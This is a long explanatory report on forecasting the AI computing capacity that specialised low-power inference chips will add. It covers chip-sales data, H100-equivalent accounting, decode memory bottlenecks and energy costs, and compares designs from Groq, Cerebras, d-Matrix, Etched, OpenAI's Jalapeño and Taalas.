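# Forecasting how much AI computing capacity specialised low-power inference chips will add

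## What is being forecast, and how the supply of AI computing is counted

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or computer code. During training, which comes first, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, over weeks or months. The weights then stay fixed during inference, when the model applies them to whatever a user sends. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, so the need for inference computing rises with use. Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable parallel chips that can also train models. A growing group of companies is designing chips only for inference, promising more output per watt of electricity. The forecast concerns how much computing capacity these chips will add to the world's supply, and how soon.

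A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and it works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the tokens are already available, so the chip can process thousands of them in parallel, and its speed depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it can perform each second. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At every step the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again but does little arithmetic on them, so memory speed is usually the limit. An 8,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer therefore needs a burst of parallel work followed by about a thousand small sequential steps. A GPU has to handle both phases as well as training. A designer who rules out training can drop the circuits that only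 training needs and choose a different balance between arithmetic and memory.

### Two meanings of "low-power"

In a data centre, "low-power" means using little energy per token. A chip may draw more than a kilowatt and still qualify if it produces enough text for the electricity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, ranks systems on a measure of this kind called "agents per megawatt", which is the number of AI agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt it draws. Small differences in efficiency matter because the AI chips sold by late 2025 would together draw over 10 gigawatts, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the first release of a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that figure.

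In a phone or laptop, "low-power" means that the chip draws little power in absolute terms, regardless of how much computing it does. The battery and the lack of cooling limit it to a few watts.

A chip that draws few watts may still do less work per watt than one that draws more, so a low wattage on a data sheet is no evidence of efficiency. The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *ai chip production* gives a rated maximum of 225 watts for the TPU v5e, a Google chip from 2023, and 1,400 watts for Nvidia's B300, which first shipped in 2025. The B300 draws about six times as much power but has nearly thirteen times the peak arithmetic rate, so it does about twice as much work per watt. Much of that difference comes from the B300 being two years newer.

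### Three kinds of chip under one label

Forecasts about "inference chips" or "AI ASICs" often lump together products with very different markets. (ASIC stands for application-specific integrated circuit, the trade's term for any chip designed around one task.)

A specialised inference chip is designed to run AI models, not to train them. Etched, an American start-up, makes these chips for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the company has raised more than $1 billion.

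Custom accelerators are AI chips that a large computing company has made mainly for its own use, often for training as well as inference. Google's TPU is the best-known example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the TPU line into versions optimised for inference (v4i, v4, v5e and v6e) and versions focused on training (v5p and v7), so one company's chips can belong to more than one category. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for which the company published its first benchmark results in August 2026, is both a custom accelerator and a specialised inference chip.

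Device chips are the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones, PCs and small electronics. Prospect magazine describes them as circuits that speed up computations on mobile devices for tasks such as voice translation and face recognition. One example is Apple's Neural Engine, which is part of the iPhone's main processor.

The choice of definition can change a headline figure severalfold. The table below shows the "ASIC share" of AI chip sales for July to September 2025, calculated from data Epoch AI published in January 2026.

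| What counts as an ASIC | Share of chips | Share of computing capacity | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU v6e only | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| All TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| The same, plus Huawei's Ascend | 58% | 34% | 19% |

ASICs made up either more than half of the market or about a twentieth of it, depending on the measure. Chip counts overstate their share of computing capacity because many of them are small. Spending understates it because they are cheaper for the capacity they provide. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, according to the estimate Epoch AI uses, while an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sells for over $20,000 and has only about one and a half times the peak arithmetic rate. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which a company designing its own chip does not pay.

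The Amazon figures in the January rows are also too high. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total, then cut the number to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own count. Lowering the quarterly figure to match, from 575,000 chips to about 325,000, reduces the middle row to roughly 45, 27 and 10 per cent, but the pattern still holds. None of the rows covers specialised inference chips in the strict sense. The closest is the v6e, which is tuned for inference but can also train models.

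### Stock, additions and the H100-equivalent

The installed stock is the capacity of all the AI chips running on a given date. Yearly additions are the capacity that arrives during a year. This year's stock equals last year's stock plus this year's additions, minus the capacity that owners retire.

Adding up the capacity of different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. The current version of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

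The H100-equivalent is based on chips' published specifications, and peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to decode, where memory matters more. This is a real weakness in a forecast about inference chips. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit arithmetic capacity. Li avoids part of the problem by applying an index of inference performance to the same sales data, but Epoch AI still gives its main figures for the stock and for quarterly sales in H100-equivalents.

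Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled during 2025, so around 13 million of them were sold that year. Fewer than 20 million were running, because buyers need time to install the chips. A lag of one quarter between delivery and use would mean about 16 million were running, and a lag of two quarters would mean about 12 million. OpenAI had the use of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

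Growth has continued at a similar pace. The stock of chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures. The January rows add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by June 2025, and multiplying these two estimates gives a total of roughly 33 million a year later. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, on sale only since late 2024, made up half of the mid-2026 stock, according to the same report.

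Nvidia leads in both chips sold and computing capacity, with a larger lead in capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that by the fourth quarter of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity. Google came second, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares. In the third-quarter sales used above, with the lower figure for Amazon, Nvidia supplied about 64 per cent of new capacity, Google 21, Amazon 6, AMD 5 and Huawei 4.

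### How fast supply is growing

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia was selling the H100 into the first rush of demand after ChatGPT. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in its sales.

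The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the trend's starting date. Epoch AI estimated a rate of 3.3 times a year by fitting data from 2022 onwards. Over three years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies quarterly sales by about 16, and 3.3-fold growth by about 36. The lower rate describes the current market better because the higher one includes the surge of 2023. If additions in 2026 grow at the lower rate, they will come to about 33 million H100-equivalents, and the total sold will be above 50 million by the end of the year.

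These rates describe capacity, but Satariano and colleagues applied them to the number of chips. They wrote that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that the figure should double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The two measures are easy to confuse because the number of chips sold and the number of H100-equivalents were both near 20 million at the end of 2025. The number of chips grows more slowly than capacity, however, because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google with most of its TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

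Fast growth also means that much of the stock is recent. When additions grow by a constant factor *g* each year and retirements are negligible, the latest year's additions make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock. At 2.5 that is 60 per cent, so a new class of chip that took a tenth of one year's additions, starting from nothing, would hold 6 per cent of the stock by the end of that year. In a market growing 1.5 times a year it would hold only about 3 per cent. A successful newcomer can therefore become visible in the totals quickly, provided that it can win a share of a market that is more than doubling each year, where a maker that only doubles its annual output loses share.

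### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI tracks the main AI chips of six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese firm Cambricon. It excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs and self-driving car chips, as well as all phone and PC chips. It counts chips delivered and does not subtract those that have been retired. Most of its estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

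The inference start-ups are not among the six, so the total includes no chips from Etched or its rivals. It also leaves out the chips that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have of their own. This gap probably matters little for the totals so far. Meta, for instance, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, while Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products over roughly the same period was $102 billion. The gap matters a good deal for a forecast of specialised inference chips, because the best public record of AI chip sales has no past growth rate for them. Their output has to be estimated from company announcements, factory orders and the history of comparable chips.

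Custom accelerators, by contrast, are already in the totals, and the 2.5-fold trend includes their growth along with the steady improvement of GPUs. A forecaster who takes that trend as a baseline and then adds Google's next inference-optimised TPU counts that chip twice.

A usable forecast therefore has to estimate how much more output the new chips deliver than the GPUs on sale at the same time, how many will be installed and when, and what they replace. The last is the easiest to forget. Suppose a company delivers a million inference chips, each with the output of two GPUs. If each one takes up memory, factory time or electricity that would otherwise have gone to a GPU, a million GPUs never get built, and the world gains the output of one million GPUs instead of two million.

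## How inference chips use less energy per token

A specialised chip can get more output than a GPU from the same power only if the GPU spends some of that power on something other than useful work. This happens during decode, when a GPU can use far more energy fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic.

### Why decode waits for memory

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 GB of the 80 GB of memory on a single H100. The chip can read at most 3.35 TB from that memory per second, enough to read all the weights about 48 times. Generating each token requires reading all the weights once, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second.

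Decoding for one user uses about a third of one per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the whole model needs 140 billion operations per token. At 48 tokens a second, that is 6.7 trillion operations a second, while the H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion.

The general rule is known as the roofline model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it to compare every major class of AI chip:

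attainable rate = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. Memory bandwidth limits speed whenever *I* is below *P*/*B*, which is about 590 operations per byte on the H100. Decode for one user performs about two operations per byte (*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, 2026). Prefill is well above this threshold. When the model reads an 8,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight for all 8,000 tokens, performing 16,000 operations per weight.

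Faster memory has not closed the gap, because arithmetic has sped up more. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, reads up to 22 TB a second, according to Jon Peddie Research. That would raise the limit in the example from 48 tokens a second to 314, but Rubin's arithmetic rate has grown even more, so at least as large a share of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

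### What batching changes

Operators get around the limit by batching, or generating tokens for many users in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's token, so with 100 users it does 200 operations per byte read. If the chip only had to read weights, about 300 users would keep the H100's arithmetic units fully busy.

The chip also has to read each user's stored context, the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Each user has a separate cache, so batching cannot spread the energy used to read it across users. Patel and Singh put the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, with 16 bits per value. The H100 in the example has 10 GB free, enough for the caches of seven short conversations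 but not for one long one.

For this reason, operators usually spread a large model over several chips. Eight H100s together have 640 GB of memory and can read 26.8 TB a second. The table shows their maximum performance with the same 70 GB of weights if memory were the only limit.

| Users at once | Context per user | Memory read per token | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 tokens | 71 GB | 376 |
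| 400 | 4,000 tokens | 1.5 GB | 17,700 |
| 13 | 128,000 tokens | 48 GB | 555 |

Batching cuts the memory traffic per token almost fiftyfold in short conversations, but most of that gain disappears in long ones, because only 13 users fit in memory and each adds 43 GB of context to every step. AI agents make long contexts more common. Zhao and Liu (2026) write in *Heterogeneous Computing* that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. Model designers have responded by compressing the cache, which DeepSeek's method makes about ten times smaller than standard attention does.

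Mixture-of-experts models make batching harder in another way. They divide parts of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 experts. In a batch of 256 users, each expert therefore processes only eight tokens on average, so the operator needs a batch 32 times as large to reuse each weight as often as in a model without experts.

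Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the weights, even for a single user. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a version that yields up to eight tokens per pass. GPUs already use both this method and batching, so a forecaster should not credit the energy savings from either to specialised chips.

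### The energy cost of fetching a weight

The table gives the energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) needed to use one 8-bit weight once and to fetch it from different kinds of memory.

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 0.1 pJ |
| Read from a 1 MB block of SRAM | 1.8 pJ |
| Read from HBM4, the newest HBM | 24 pJ |
| Read from LPDDR5, the memory in phones and laptops | 59 pJ |
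| Read from DDR5, ordinary server memory | 235 pJ |

The arithmetic and SRAM figures come from *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) and apply to chips made on a 7-nanometre process. The other figures follow from the power and bandwidth that Ma and Patterson list for each type of memory.

Fetching a weight from HBM4 thus takes about 240 times as much energy as using it. Published figures for external memory vary. *Any-Rate* (2026) uses 3.7 pJ per bit, or about 30 pJ per byte, while *LLM Inference in a Flash!* uses 7 pJ per bit, or 56 pJ per byte. Some figures are much higher, such as the 1,300 to 2,600 pJ per 64-bit access that Patel and Singh quote, but these describe chips of the 45-nanometre era. A summary by the chip-design software company Cadence reports that the energy of a DRAM access fell 6.3-fold between that generation and 7 nanometres. Converting the old figures to bytes and dividing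 by 6.3 gives 26 to 52 pJ per byte, in line with the newer ones.

At 24 pJ per byte, memory reads for the single user on eight H100s use about 1.7 joules per token, while the arithmetic on the weights uses 0.007 joules. The reads use 0.037 joules per token with 400 users and short contexts, and 1.2 joules with 13 users and long contexts.

These calculations leave much of a busy GPU's power use unexplained. Eight H100s running at their rated 700 watts each and writing 17,700 tokens a second would use 0.32 joules per token. Memory reads and arithmetic account for only 0.044 joules of that, or 0.09 joules at the higher of the two DRAM figures. The rest goes to moving data within the chip, control circuits, leakage, links between chips, and arithmetic units that draw power even when idle. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) highlights the power drawn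 by idle arithmetic units. A GPU waiting for memory may draw less than its rated power, so the true remainder is probably smaller. Even so, a chip that only reduced the energy used to read external memory would save little in heavily batched service with short contexts.

Storing each weight in fewer bits proportionally reduces the energy needed to fetch it, on GPUs as well as on specialised inference chips. Fetching a 4-bit weight takes half the energy of fetching an 8-bit weight.

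### Weights in SRAM: Groq and Cerebras

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, set out to avoid external memory by keeping the whole model in SRAM. Reading 70 GB from SRAM takes about 0.12 joules, a fourteenth of the energy needed to read it from HBM4. Groq's design also has no caches and no circuits for ordering competing requests at run time. Its compiler fixes in advance what each part of the chip does in every clock cycle, so a model can run through a long chain of chips on a fixed timetable.

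But SRAM takes up a lot of space. Each bit needs six transistors, and *More than MACs* (2025) notes that recent manufacturing processes have hardly shrunk the cells. Groq's first chip has 230 MB, so 70 GB of weights fill about 300 chips. Each user with a 4,000-token context needs the SRAM of another six chips, and a user with a 128,000-token context needs nearly 190. A token passes through the chips one stage at a time, so most of them are idle but still drawing power unless other users' tokens follow close behind. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that adding SRAM to a chip shortens memory delays but significantly raises its static energy use, which is the energy it consumes whether or not it is computing.

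Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) lists Cerebras's WSE-3 chip with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes (21,000 TB) a second and 44 GB of SRAM, so two chips can hold the 70 GB model. Communication within a wafer also takes less energy, which *WaferLLM* (2025) puts at tenths of a picojoule per bit, compared with tens of picojoules between chips on a circuit board.

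With that much bandwidth, memory no longer limits speed. The WSE-3 could read an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, 1.3 million times a second, but it generates only about 1,900 tokens a second per user on such a model, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Much of the difference probably arises because the processing cores have to exchange results at every layer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates that each exchange must take no more than about a microsecond, or the extra bandwidth is wasted.

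Researchers at the large chip designers doubt that SRAM alone is the most efficient choice. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, find that designs based on DRAM, the family that includes HBM, produce more tokens per watt and per dollar. Ma and Patterson, at Google, point out that language models outgrew on-chip SRAM and that Groq and Cerebras both had to add external DRAM later. Nvidia and Google build their main AI chips around HBM, which is a reason for some caution, but the calculations above support the same conclusion. Once 400 users share each read, HBM uses 0.037 joules per token, less than a third of what SRAM uses for a single user. An SRAM machine can also batch users, but their contexts soon fill its memory.

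Nvidia nevertheless paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire its core team. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPU, which has no HBM and is part of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. The deal is consistent with the findings of Nvidia's own researchers if its purpose is speed for individual users. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was still defending HBM at the CES trade show in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why SRAM isn't here to eat HBM's lunch*, he argued that flexibility matters because AI workloads keep changing.

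### SRAM with cheap memory: d-Matrix

The Corsair accelerator from d-Matrix combines SRAM with LPDDR5. It performs multiplications inside the SRAM arrays, so the weights do not have to cross the chip before use. The LPDDR5 holds whatever does not fit in the SRAM. d-Matrix (2026) presents the combination mainly as a way to avoid HBM and the advanced packaging it requires.

Corsair's external memory, LPDDR5, needs about 2.4 times as much energy per byte as HBM4, and one module delivers 51 GB a second, compared with 1,638 GB for an HBM4 stack. Corsair is therefore efficient only as long as the data it reads at every step stay in SRAM. A large model with long contexts needs either many cards or frequent reads from the slower external memory.

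### Lower voltage: Etched

Etched's main energy saving comes from the arithmetic circuits. A digital circuit computes by charging and discharging tiny wires and transistor gates, and the energy of each cycle is

*E* = *C* × *V*²

where *C* is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuit holds at a given voltage, and *V* is the supply voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) puts the voltage of its arithmetic blocks at under half that of most AI chips. The company also reports that it can run very large mixture-of-experts models at over 80 per cent of peak speed, whereas other chips often slow themselves down to avoid overheating and sustain less than half.

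The saving applies only to the blocks that run at the lower voltage. If those blocks would otherwise take 60 per cent of a chip's power, halving their voltage cuts the total by 45 per cent, so the same power yields 1.8 times the output. If they would take 20 per cent, output rises by less than a fifth. Low voltage therefore helps most in prefill and in large batches, when the arithmetic units are busy, and does little when decoding for a single user. Etched also describes it as a technique for high-throughput work.

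Lowering the voltage also has drawbacks. Transistors switch more slowly, so the chip needs more of them working in parallel to maintain its speed. Each operation takes longer, so they leak current for longer, and small differences between them cause more timing errors. Delivering the same power at half the voltage takes twice the current, which quadruples the heat lost in a given wire. Etched had to redesign the power supply and cooling along with the chip. Its announcement gives no figure for energy per token, so the size of the net saving is unknown.

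For decode, Etched joins the SRAM of all the chips in a cluster into one shared pool, backed by HBM. Its earlier design, Sohu, ran only transformers. The current system also runs Mamba, a different type of model, according to Etched's funding announcement (2026). This lowers the risk that a change in model design will make the hardware useless.

### Shorter distances for data: OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño keeps HBM and cuts the energy used between the memory and the arithmetic units. Part of its method comes from Google's TPU. In an ordinary processor, fetching numbers and issuing instructions takes far more energy than an 8-bit calculation. Jouppi (2025) explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* how the TPU reduced this overhead with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass data directly to their neighbours. The array uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts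 the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

A large array is efficient only when there is enough work to fill it. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-wide array, which leaves 41 per cent of the array's columns empty across the two passes. A 64-wide array would need five passes but leave only 6 per cent empty. Small batches cause a similar problem, because with eight users the array can apply each weight only eight times before it has to load another. Jalapeño also has a systolic array, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it supports smaller matrix shapes than the TPU. They add that TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Etched's chips all have very large arrays, which can require large batches or matrices that divide exactly into array-sized blocks.

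The larger change is in the memory. On a GPU, a request for data goes through a complicated system shared by all the cores. Jalapeño has 64 slices of processing cores, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* explains that each slice has its own portion of HBM. The software places weights and stored context next to the core that will use them. A separate network handles the few exchanges that every layer needs, and a simpler general network carries the rest. Shan and colleagues say this arrangement saves a lot of power compared with Nvidia's and Google's designs.

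On published specifications, Jalapeño has roughly twice the memory bandwidth per watt of Rubin, the best GPU, but about the same arithmetic per watt. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and has 15.4 TB a second of bandwidth, or 22 GB a second per watt. Rubin is rated at 1,800 to 2,300 watts for its two processor dies together, which gives 10 to 12 GB a second per watt. In 4-bit arithmetic, Jalapeño performs 19 trillion operations a second per watt and Rubin 15 to 19 trillion. OpenAI reported that Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in its first benchmarks.

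Jalapeño's speed also depends on factors other than bandwidth. Bandwidth alone would allow 128 of the chips to generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user, but ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI acknowledges the real system falls well short of that, partly because data take time to travel.

The design also moves work into software. Jalapeño's cores have to request data before they need it, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that this is harder to predict than the explicit transfers most rival chips use. Engineers tune the code for each operation almost by hand, and some of these programs run to 3,000 lines. OpenAI's AI coding agent, Codex, now does much of this work, and it brought three models outside the original plan to high performance within two months. A company without such a tool, or with many different models to serve, would find the approach costly.

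### A model fixed in the wiring: Taalas

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has taken specialisation furthest. Its HC1 chip runs only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the factory builds the model's weights into read-only memory on the chip when it makes the wiring. AI Central reports that a single transistor stores four bits and performs the associated multiplication, so the weights travel almost no distance between memory and arithmetic. SRAM on the same chip holds the stored context and small adjustments to the model.

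The HC1 generates nearly 17,000 tokens a second for one user. AI Central gives the card's power as about 200 watts and TrendForce gives the chip's rating as 250 watts, which implies 0.012 to 0.015 joules per token. For one user, reading the weights of the model it runs from HBM4, at 8 bits each, would take about 0.2 joules per token before any other energy use.

Model size is the main technical obstacle. The 8-billion-parameter model already fills a chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. At the same density, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about nine chips and a trillion-parameter model about 125, each with its own wiring. Stored context is also a problem, because by Patel and Singh's figures the 8-billion-parameter model needs 537 MB for 4,000 tokens, more than twice the SRAM on Groq's first chip. Taalas must therefore compress the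 context heavily or keep it short, which suits voice assistants and simple queries better than coding agents.

The chip also becomes obsolete when its model does. Taalas reduces this problem by changing only two of the many mask layers, the stencils used to print a chip, for each new model. The company says it can produce a chip for a new model in two months.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

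Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, operators can use different hardware for each phase. Many already run the two phases on separate servers, but with the same kind of GPU. Zhao and Liu argue that designers should build a different accelerator for each phase. Similarly, d-Matrix's customers use GPUs for prefill and Corsair cards for decode, and Nvidia uses the Groq 3 LPU for decode alongside its Rubin GPUs.

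The operator then has to send the stored context from one chip to the other. For an 8,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model, this context is about 2.6 GB. At 30 pJ per bit, sending it takes about 0.6 joules, or 0.0006 joules per token for a 1,000-token answer, which is too little energy to be a real objection to using two chips.

OpenAI objects that separate prefill and decode chips can sit idle. If an operator buys the two types in exactly the right proportion and the average prompt then doubles in length while answers stay the same, the prefill chips can handle only half as many requests. Half of the decode capacity then sits idle but still draws power for memory and networking. Jalapeño handles both phases and switches off the blocks that a phase does not need. Zhao and Liu reply that an operator can rebalance a mixed system by changing its parts, without waiting for a new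 generation of chips. That requires spare chips of the right type, and supply is tight today, so OpenAI's concern seems more practical.

A decode-only chip relies on GPUs for prefill, so a forecaster should include the power those GPUs use when assessing its performance per watt. Each sale of such a chip also creates some demand for GPUs while replacing some.

### Analogue, optical and brain-inspired chips

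Some designers want to replace digital arithmetic. An analogue chip can store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell and multiply by passing a current through it, and an optical chip calculates with light. Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips imitate neurons, often by computing only when a signal arrives. In the energy table, a digital multiplication uses only 0.1 pJ, so eliminating it would save less than half a per cent of the energy needed to fetch a weight from HBM and use it. These chips therefore also have to reduce data movement by storing the model where they compute, which gives them the same capacity limits as SRAM designs. Analogue and optical chips also use energy to convert signals to and from digital form.

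Digital circuits are also becoming more energy-efficient. *More than MACs* extrapolates current trends and concludes that within a decade a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation, the basic step of a brain-inspired chip.

Few of these designs have reached the market. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 120 commercial accelerators. It classes five as analogue, from AIStorm, Aspinity and Mythic, and none as optical. IBM's NorthPole is the best-known chip with brain-inspired origins, but it does ordinary digital arithmetic, at 8, 4 or 2 bits, on 256 cores. The accelerator that IBM planned to release in 2026 is Spyre, not NorthPole. Patel and Singh judge that neither neuromorphic nor optical computing is ready for production at the scale of leading models.

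Shortening the path to ordinary memory looks closer to practical use. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the processor into the bottom layer of an HBM stack would deliver the same bandwidth for a half to a third of the power. *RPU* (2026) proposes HBM with less capacity per stack, because larger memory chips have longer internal wires and use more energy per bit. GPU makers could adopt either idea as easily as makers of inference chips could, and specialised chips would then have to compete with more efficient GPUs.

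## Measuring the efficiency gain and converting it into capacity

To turn an energy saving into a capacity forecast, a forecaster has to choose a unit of output. Analysts use peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth, tokens per second per megawatt and concurrent agents per megawatt. For chips with unusual memory, estimates based on peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

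### The same chip in different units

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the published specifications of GPUs and specialised accelerators side by side. The table converts the paper's figures for two SRAM-based chips into multiples of one H100.

| Unit | Groq's first chip | Cerebras's WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 0.095 | 63 |
| Memory bandwidth | 24 | 6,300 |
| Capacity of the memory that holds the weights | 0.003 | 0.55 |

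A million Groq chips would count as 95,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and as 24 million by memory bandwidth, about 250 times as many. The arithmetic count is rough because the Groq rate appears to be for 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 rate for 8-bit. The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits, which would double the arithmetic count to about 190,000, but the bandwidth count would still be more than 100 times as large.

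Measuring the chips' capacity by arithmetic speed underestimates what they can serve during decode, which depends on memory speed. Measuring it by memory bandwidth overestimates what they can serve, because a large model has to be spread over so many chips. Golden and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs anywhere from two to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. In their model, Groq is among the best options for decode if the chips exchange data instantly, but not if the exchanges take a realistic amount of time.

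Tokens per second per megawatt avoids the problem by measuring the output of a whole system. A watt is a joule per second, so this unit is tokens per joule multiplied by a million. The figure can still be ambiguous, because with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, counting all tokens gives a result nine times as high as counting only output tokens. The power used in the calculation may be the chip's rated maximum, its measured draw or the draw of the entire site. Response speed also affects the figure, because an operator can raise total output by serving more users at once on each chip, which makes each user wait longer.

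Agents per megawatt accounts for waiting by setting a minimum speed for each agent and a maximum delay before the answer begins. The tester adds agents until the system misses one of these targets. This is the closest of the four units to what an operator sells, but the result applies only to the chosen model, speed and pattern of requests.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Few chips have been tested that way, so a count of the world's capacity still has to start from specifications. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual arithmetic. The resulting Inference Performance Index (IPI) estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once.

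The calculation starts with a fixed workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens to process, similar to a request from a coding agent that has just received a test result. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the calculation then uses each chip's arithmetic rate, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips and support for low-precision arithmetic.

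Memory capacity can limit how many users the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the previous section serves at once. At 262,000 tokens, each user's cache takes about 86 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, of which the weights take 70 GB, so six users fit. Doubling the memory would raise that to 14, whereas doubling the arithmetic rate would not change it.

By this index, one GB300 (the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large racks) has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, the last major chip of the previous generation. The difference in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The index measures capacity per chip, and the GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H200, so the gain per watt is about fourfold.

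Measured by the index, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6 for 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell GPUs explain most of the difference. They made up half of the arithmetic capacity in mid-2026 but 73 per cent of the agent capacity, so they provided 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic as the other chips. Google's TPU v7 contributed another 14 per cent of agent capacity.

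Ordinary GPUs were therefore already delivering large gains in inference, and a forecast that uses the 2.6-fold figure as its baseline will overstate the importance of specialised chips. The 4.6-fold figure, however, would be too high a baseline for later years. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total is likely to slow. The step between generations is also smaller on the index, where Nvidia's VR200, the rack version of Rubin, scores about 2.2 times the GB300.

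Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth factor, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have sold but not errors in the index. The index does not account for how mature the software is or how efficiently particular models run. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the measured throughput of the GB300 was about half the modelled value.

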